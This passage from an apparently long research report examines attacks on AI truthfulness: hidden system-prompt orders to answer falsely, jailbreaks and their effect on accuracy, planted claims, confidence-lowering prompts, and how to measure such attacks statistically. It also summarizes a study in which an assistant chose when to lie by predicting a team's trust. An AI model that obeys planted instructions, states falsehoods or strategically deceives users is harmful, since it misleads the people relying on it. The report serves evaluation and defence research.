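Another model checked GPT-4o's replies to the questions in their original style and found that only 66% gave a wrong answer with a plausible, usable explanation. The rest presumably included refusals and unconvincing answers, so accuracy near zero doesn't mean that almost every reply was a persuasive lie.

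### A test of knowledge or of obedience?

The obvious objection is that the models did what the prompt told them, and the prompt even supplied the answer to avoid. SECA excluded orders to answer falsely for this reason. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the low scores also point to obedience, as DeepSeek-R1's near-zero scores did in the distractor tests.

Zhou and colleagues reasonably reply that the order need not come from the user. In their threat model, an attacker has altered the system prompt, and the user sees only an ordinary question and a confident answer. The security failure is then that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The thalidomide experiment worked in much the same way, except that the hidden instructions were in the user's message.

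This reply justifies testing hidden orders, but it also changes what the test measures. Training the model on more facts about burns wouldn't help, since it already had the right answer. Training would instead have to cover who may give the model orders and whether the user would agree to them. Refusing to state any falsehood would prevent the model from writing a quack doctor's dialogue or the wrong options in a quiz.

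Some of the study's other results are harder to attribute to obedience. Rewriting questions in slang lowered the average accuracy of three models from 95.2% to 85.5% with no attacker involved, although the rewriting can also change a question's meaning. Another attack used an automated search, which needs access to the model's internals, to find text to add after the question. With one such addition, two small open models gave a wrong answer and a plausible explanation 61% and 66% of the time.

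The models in this study are now old, but Mythos 5.1's results on MASK show that a leading model of September 2026 still sometimes stated a falsehood when a system prompt told it to, at least when it judged the falsehood minor. *MedMisBench* is better evidence for planted claims that come without an instruction, since one misleading sentence overturned more than a third of GPT-5.4's correct medical answers.

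### Do jailbreaks make answers less accurate?

Jailbreak researchers have their own reason to measure accuracy, because a jailbroken model might give a would-be bomb maker instructions that don't work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define the tax as the share of a model's normal accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy.

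The second accuracy figure counts only the questions the model answered when jailbroken. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right but only 54% when jailbroken, the tax is 36/90, or 40%.

Few people can judge whether bomb instructions are correct, so the researchers made models refuse harmless subjects that are easy to grade. They instructed or trained some models to refuse mathematics or biology questions. For another model, they reworded arithmetic problems to mention things like bombs, which triggered its existing safety training. As a check, they replaced the bombs with harmless subjects such as unicorns and kept only the problems that the model could still solve.

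They then applied eight jailbreaks. Filling the prompt with examples of an assistant complying reduced accuracy only slightly. Having another model rewrite the request reduced it by up to 92% in mathematics, perhaps partly because the rewrites sometimes lost information from the question. Some jailbreaks recovered nearly all of the original accuracy, so the refusal training itself had done little damage.

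The tax is much smaller for newer, more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum reasoning effort. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on the tax as a safeguard.

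A low jailbreak tax, meaning that a jailbreak barely reduces the quality of a model's answers, makes misuse worse because criminals get better help. It is mildly good news for an ordinary user whose assistant picks up jailbreak text from a web page, since a capable model can apparently answer well despite a lot of strange wording. But these jailbreaks were designed to get correct answers, so the result doesn't show how the same models would cope with an attacker who wants wrong ones.

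An earlier study, *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2024) by Rao, Vashistha and others, did include attackers of that kind. According to Vashistha's summary in *Factuality Evaluation Using Reasoning and World Modeling* (2026), the researchers assembled more than 3,700 attack prompts, and the attacks worked on every model except text-davinci-002. Role-play was the most successful method, and it sometimes fooled GPT-4, which the researchers used to grade the results.

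Vashistha concludes that jailbreaks reduce models' ability to state facts correctly, but one of the example attacks orders the model to say that Paris is the capital of Germany. A model that gives this false answer is obeying the prompt, as in JailFlip, rather than losing accuracy as a side effect. The jailbreak tax is better evidence of a side effect because the attackers in that case wanted the right answer.

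### Is the present priority justified?

The severity of misuse is a strong argument for testing it first. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI judges that Astra, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A single successful attack could harm a great many people, while a false answer usually harms one person at a time. The person who gets a false answer also wants the truth and may check elsewhere, whereas a criminal who has jailbroken a model will not report the problem.

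Frequency could change this comparison. If assistants answered 100 million health questions a day and one answer in a million contained a planted falsehood, 100 answers a day would contain one. These numbers are invented, and the real rate is unknown because the field audits tested selected questions instead of ordinary use. The case for prioritizing harmful compliance therefore rests on how bad the worst outcome could be, not on a comparison of total harm.

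Developers also focus on harmful compliance because they have limited time before a release, and a list of forbidden topics is much shorter than a list of facts someone might want to falsify. But they already test ordinary accuracy on a sample of questions, and they could test accuracy under attack the same way.

Another defense of current practice is that security teams already test for prompt injection. Their work protects truthfulness when an attack depends on a planted instruction, and recent models resist such instructions far better than earlier ones. It offers less protection against a planted claim that contains no instruction, as the CorruptRAG experiments showed.

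Severity also can't justify everything the safety benchmarks include. HarmBench devotes 100 of its 510 behaviors to copyrighted text, and AILuminate has as many prompts about sexual content as about weapons of mass destruction. It would be hard to argue that testing for copyrighted text or sexual content should take priority over testing for a planted lie about which medicines are safe in pregnancy.

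## How should attacks on truthfulness and usefulness be measured?

Assistants make mistakes even without an attack, and the same assistant can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A test therefore has to separate the attack's effect from errors that would have happened anyway. The simplest way is a paired test, in which the tester asks each question with and without the attack and compares the two answers.

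### Pairing and repetition

Pairing, which means testing the attacked and clean systems on the same questions, helps because questions vary in difficulty. If each system gets a different set, a gap between their scores may only mean that one set was harder.

Even with pairing, a model's answers vary randomly from run to run. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analyzing such tests, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this but advises against turning down the model's randomness setting to reduce the variation.

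Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated how much it helps to pair results by question and to average over repeated runs on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When two models score near 50%, the smallest difference that single unpaired runs can reliably detect is about 11 percentage points. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared different models, but the same arithmetic applies when comparing one model with and without an attack.

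Repeating questions can't make up for having too few. Asking five questions 1,000 times each gives a precise result for those five but little information about others. Ten rewordings of one question don't count as ten questions either, because they tend to succeed or fail together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats all the rewordings of a question as one unit when it estimates uncertainty. It also cites a finding that the margins of error from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

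The same paper uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them must be noise, so an attack has to produce a clearly larger difference to count as having an effect.

### One example, several results

Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly without an attack. The tester then repeats the questions with the attack and gets these results:

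| Without the attack | With the attack | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 630 |
| Right | The attacker's answer | 200 |
| Right | Another error | 40 |
| Right | Refusal | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 80 |

The system now gets 650 questions right, so its accuracy has fallen 25 percentage points, from 90% to 65%. It no longer correctly answers 270 of the 900 questions it got right before, or 30%. It gives the attacker's answer to 200 of those 900, which is a targeted success rate of 22.2%. Each of these figures is correct but can be misleading on its own.

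The 25-point fall in accuracy doesn't show what replaced the right answers. It would have been just as large if the attack had caused 250 refusals and no false answers, which would be much less dangerous for a patient asking about a medicine.

The 30% loss leaves out the 20 answers that improved and includes some changes that happened by chance. If a second run without the attack also turned 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, about 20 of the 270 losses would probably have happened anyway, so the net fall of 25 points would be the better estimate of the attack's effect. Reporting losses as a percentage of right answers can also make a small effect look large. If a system got 100 of 1,000 questions right before the attack, losing 30% of them would lower its accuracy by only 3 points.

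The 22.2% targeted success rate leaves out the 70 right answers that the attack turned into other errors or refusals. This rate can also fall without any gain in accuracy. A defense that turned 150 of the attacker's answers into refusals would cut it to 5.6% but leave accuracy at 65%. The tester should also count how often the attacker's answer appears without the attack, because it may be a popular misconception that the system sometimes repeats anyway. If the attack works through a web page, the tester should separately measure how often the page reaches the system and how often the answer then repeats the page's claim, as the WARP study did.

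With pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in accuracy runs from about 22 to 28 points. This assumes 1,000 independent questions. If they were 100 questions in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of each question succeeded or failed together, the margin of error would grow from 3 points to more than 9.

### Stated confidence

An assistant can limit the harm of a wrong answer by saying that it's unsure, but only if its stated confidence is reliable. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence. They then compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

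calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a system gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, a gap of 20 points. It gives another 50 at 60% confidence and gets 60% right, a gap of zero. Its calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 10 points.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for prompt changes that would make a model state lower confidence. Some attacks made typing errors or changed words in the user's question. Another added a string of words to the system prompt, which lowered average confidence by at most about 30 points, on the small model Llama-3-8B. Across all tests, that attack lowered average confidence by 10.3 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.6 for GPT-3.5, both of which are now old models.

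As a control, the researchers also added random words related to confidence. These lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by only 0.3 points, so the search affected confidence. It had much less effect on the answers, since the optimized words changed 55.9% of the model's right answers and random words changed 45.2%. Without the control, a reader might attribute the whole 55.9% to the search.

The study's introduction also reports that as many as 100% of right answers changed. Some of the tests behind that figure had very few right answers to change. In one, the published percentages imply that Llama-3-8B got only 7 of 200 questions right when it reasoned step by step, compared with 126 when it answered directly. Such a large gap suggests a fault in how the test read the model's answers.

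A change in calibration error is hard to interpret by itself. If a system states 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, its calibration error is 20 points. An attack that lowers both figures to 60% removes the calibration error, even though the system now gives more wrong answers. In Obadinma and Zhu's tests, calibration error usually rose for GPT-4o, but the results for Llama-3-70B were mixed. They studied only attacks that lower confidence. An attack that raises confidence in a false answer would be more dangerous, since the user would have less reason to check it.

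### Scoring errors and abstentions

Ordinary accuracy scores a false answer and "I don't know" both as zero, even though a user may act on a confident false answer but knows to look elsewhere after "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this scoring rewards guessing, because a guess is sometimes right and an abstention never gets points.

The paper proposes a scoring rule with a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

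p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects to 3.

With a 75% threshold, the system in the example scores 900 − 3 × 100 = 600 points without the attack. Under attack it has 650 right answers, 320 wrong ones and 30 refusals, so it scores 650 − 3 × 320 = −310. If it had abstained on those 320 questions, it would have scored 650 with the same 65% accuracy.

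*Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends stating the confidence threshold in the prompt. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applied a 4-point penalty for wrong answers without telling the products it tested, so that it could measure their normal behavior. That seems better for testing attacks, because ordinary users don't announce a penalty for mistakes. Stating the penalty also may not change a model's behavior much. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept giving wrong answers even when the stated penalty far outweighed the reward. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

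The threshold rule treats all wrong answers the same. If the system states its confidence as a percentage, the tester can also use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between that confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.30 at 55%.

### Correcting for the grader

Many studies use a language model to decide whether each attack succeeded, and these graders make mistakes. Suppose one catches 90% of successful attacks, wrongly flags 5% of failed ones, and reports a success rate of 14%. If the true rate is θ, then

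0.14 = 0.90 × θ + 0.05 × (1 − θ) = 0.05 + 0.85 × θ,

so θ = 0.09 / 0.85, or about 10.6%. In 1,000 attacks, about 106 would succeed and the grader would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 45 of the 894 failures, for a total of 140.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

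Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the grader flags, here 90%. Specificity is the share of failed attacks that it leaves unflagged, here 95%. A tester estimates both by having people label a sample of the answers the grader graded.

That sample also adds uncertainty. If people had labeled 100 successes and 100 failures, the researchers' method would give a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15% for the true rate. Because most attacks fail, most of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, and labeling more failures would narrow the interval most. False alarms also mean that, with this grader, the observed success rate would be about 5% even if a defense stopped every attack.

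The correction can backfire if the grader's error rates differ between the systems a tester compares. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a grader's reliability as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a grader that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect grader. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using the same correction for both models could make the more accurate one appear clearly worse.

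Fiedler compared models rather than attacks, but a false answer designed to convince users might also convince a grader. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) proposes measuring how often superficial cues turn a grader's correct judgments into wrong ones. Testers should therefore estimate the grader's errors separately for clean and attacked answers, and do the same for any model that checks whether a reworded question keeps its meaning. They should also give the grader a verified answer for comparison, because a planted document could mislead the grader as well as the assistant.

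### Severity and attacker effort

A success rate counts a wrong film date and a fatal drug dose equally. Weighting errors by severity can correct this, but the choice of weights can determine which attack ranks as worse. Suppose one attack causes 200 trivial errors and another causes 5 that could kill someone. The second attack is worse, by 500 to 200, if a dangerous error counts as much as 100 trivial ones, but the first is worse, by 200 to 150, if it counts as much as 30.

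*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes matching penalties to real harms as impractical, because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. Testers can still publish the number of errors at each level of severity, so that a hospital and a film website can apply their own weights. If testers also publish a weighted total, they should choose the weights before seeing the results. JailFlipBench takes a simpler approach and includes only questions where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

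The number of attempts an attacker gets can change a result just as much. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts. Someone testing prompts on their own copy of a model can make 30 attempts and keep the best, but someone who plants a web page can't make each reader ask the same question 30 times. Studies should therefore report success on a single attempt as well as the best of several, along with the number of queries and planted documents and what the attacker knew. A long search may still be worthwhile if the attacker can reuse the result, as with Obadinma and Zhu's optimized words.

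A test of a defense also needs an adaptive attack, because testing only with attacks designed before the defense existed may greatly overstate its protection. For example, TRIS's fast checks worked well until the attackers paraphrased the question. The adaptive attacker should have the same budget as the ordinary one. Otherwise, a higher success rate may only reflect more attempts.

### When people disagree about the truth

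Lee, Zeng and colleagues' correction assumes that people agree on the right answer or have a rule for settling disagreements. For established facts, the tester can specify the accepted answer, its source and its date before the test. The date matters because the right answer can change, for example when a drug is recalled.

For disputed questions, evaluators can use a paired test to measure influence without deciding which side is right. If an assistant favors one side of a policy debate in 50 of 100 runs without a planted page and in 80 of 100 runs with it, the page has clearly influenced the assistant. Whether that influence is harmful depends on how much weight the page deserves. Reviewers can judge the page's evidence, preferably without knowing who planted it, and check whether the assistant still describes the main positions fairly.

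### What users believe and do

A false answer does little harm if the user rejects it, so the most realistic tests include people. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied 25 teams of three university students. Each team played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered individually, saw the assistant's answer and discussed the question. They then divided points among their teammates and the assistant according to whose answers they trusted. The team earned the points it had given to those who answered correctly.

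For the first 10 rounds, the assistant was honest and 75% accurate. In the other 15, it chose when to lie by predicting how the team's trust would change. When it lied, it agreed with the team's most accurate player so far, provided that player was wrong in that round, so the false answer had the support of someone the team had reason to trust.

The researchers tried two ways of predicting trust. An assistant that used a neural network trained on players' behavior significantly lowered the scores of 13 teams (p < 0.01). An assistant that used a simpler psychological model also lowered scores on average, but with 12 teams the effect could have been chance (p = 0.12). The abstract of the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 still describes both attacks as effective.

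The teams learned to distrust the assistant only after it had done significant harm. They saw the right answer after every round, which users of ordinary assistants rarely do, so distrust might take even longer to develop outside the game. The experiment's main weakness is that every team faced the attack in the later rounds. A control group with an honest assistant throughout would have shown how much scores changed for other reasons, such as practice or fatigue.

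*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested whether a persuasive explanation makes people trust a wrong answer. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 exam questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. The answer was right in 10 cases and wrong in 30. In the roughly 65% of ratings where participants said they had relied on the explanation, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

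When participants relied on their own knowledge, trust fell from 5.76 for right answers to 4.47 for wrong ones, but they relied on it in only about a fifth of their ratings of wrong answers. Trust in wrong answers was about one point higher on hard questions than on easy ones. Explanations were most persuasive when they resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. A test that uses only easy questions, or crude false answers, would therefore underestimate the danger.

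Fan and colleagues describe their main result as a positive "trust miscalibration gap", but they define the gap as trust in wrong answers minus trust in right ones, which gives −0.06. Their result instead shows that people who relied on explanations trusted right and wrong answers about equally. That trust was moderate, with ratings near the middle of the scale.

The study also measured what people reported rather than what they did, and three-quarters of the answers they saw were wrong, far more than users of a good assistant would normally see. A more informative test would have people answer a question, show each person a clean or attacked response at random, and let them change their answer. The tester could then count how many switched from right to wrong, as in the table for the AI system.

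### A minimum set of figures

The set of measures below was put together for this report and is not an established standard. The right-hand column applies it to one of Obadinma and Zhu's tests, in which GPT-4o answered 200 questions from StrategyQA and stated its confidence. The attack replaced, swapped or removed words in each question.

| Figure to report | GPT-4o on StrategyQA |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access and budget | Could edit the question and see the answer and stated confidence; no number of attempts in the GPT-4o results |
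| Clean accuracy | 63%, calculated from other figures |
| Accuracy under attack | About 66%, calculated from other figures |
| Right answers lost, wrong answers corrected | 47 of 126 lost; about 53 of 74 corrected |
| Success at the attacker's goal | Lower stated confidence on 51% of questions |
| Refusals and added time or cost | Not reported |
| Result of a null test or control | None for this attack |
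| Average confidence | 88.6% → 82.5% |
| Calibration error | 25.9 → 17.8 points |
| Grader's error rates | Not reported; short fixed answers make grading easier |
| Margin of error | Not reported; about ±10 points for the change in accuracy |
| Severity of the errors | Not rated |
| Effect on users' decisions | Not tested |

The study reports that the attack changed 37.3% of right answers and 71.6% of wrong ones. With 200 questions, these percentages are consistent with 47 of 126 right answers and 53 of 74 wrong ones. StrategyQA's questions have yes-or-no answers, so changing a wrong answer normally makes it right. The attack would therefore leave 132 right answers, made up of 79 of the original 126 and 53 new ones.

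The calibration figures support this calculation. The gap between average confidence and overall accuracy can't exceed the calibration error. Under attack, average confidence was 82.5% and the calibration error was 17.8 points, so accuracy must have been at least 64.7%, slightly above the 63% without the attack.

The share of right answers that an attack changes doesn't show whether the attack lowers accuracy. This attack changed more than a third of GPT-4o's right answers, but the estimated change in accuracy was a gain of 3 points, well within the margin of error. Small edits changed GPT-4o's wrong answers more often, probably because it was less sure of them. The attack also lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence, but GPT-4o had been overconfident, so its confidence ended up closer to its accuracy. GPT-4o still gave new wrong answers to 47 questions, which would matter to anyone who asked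 one of them.
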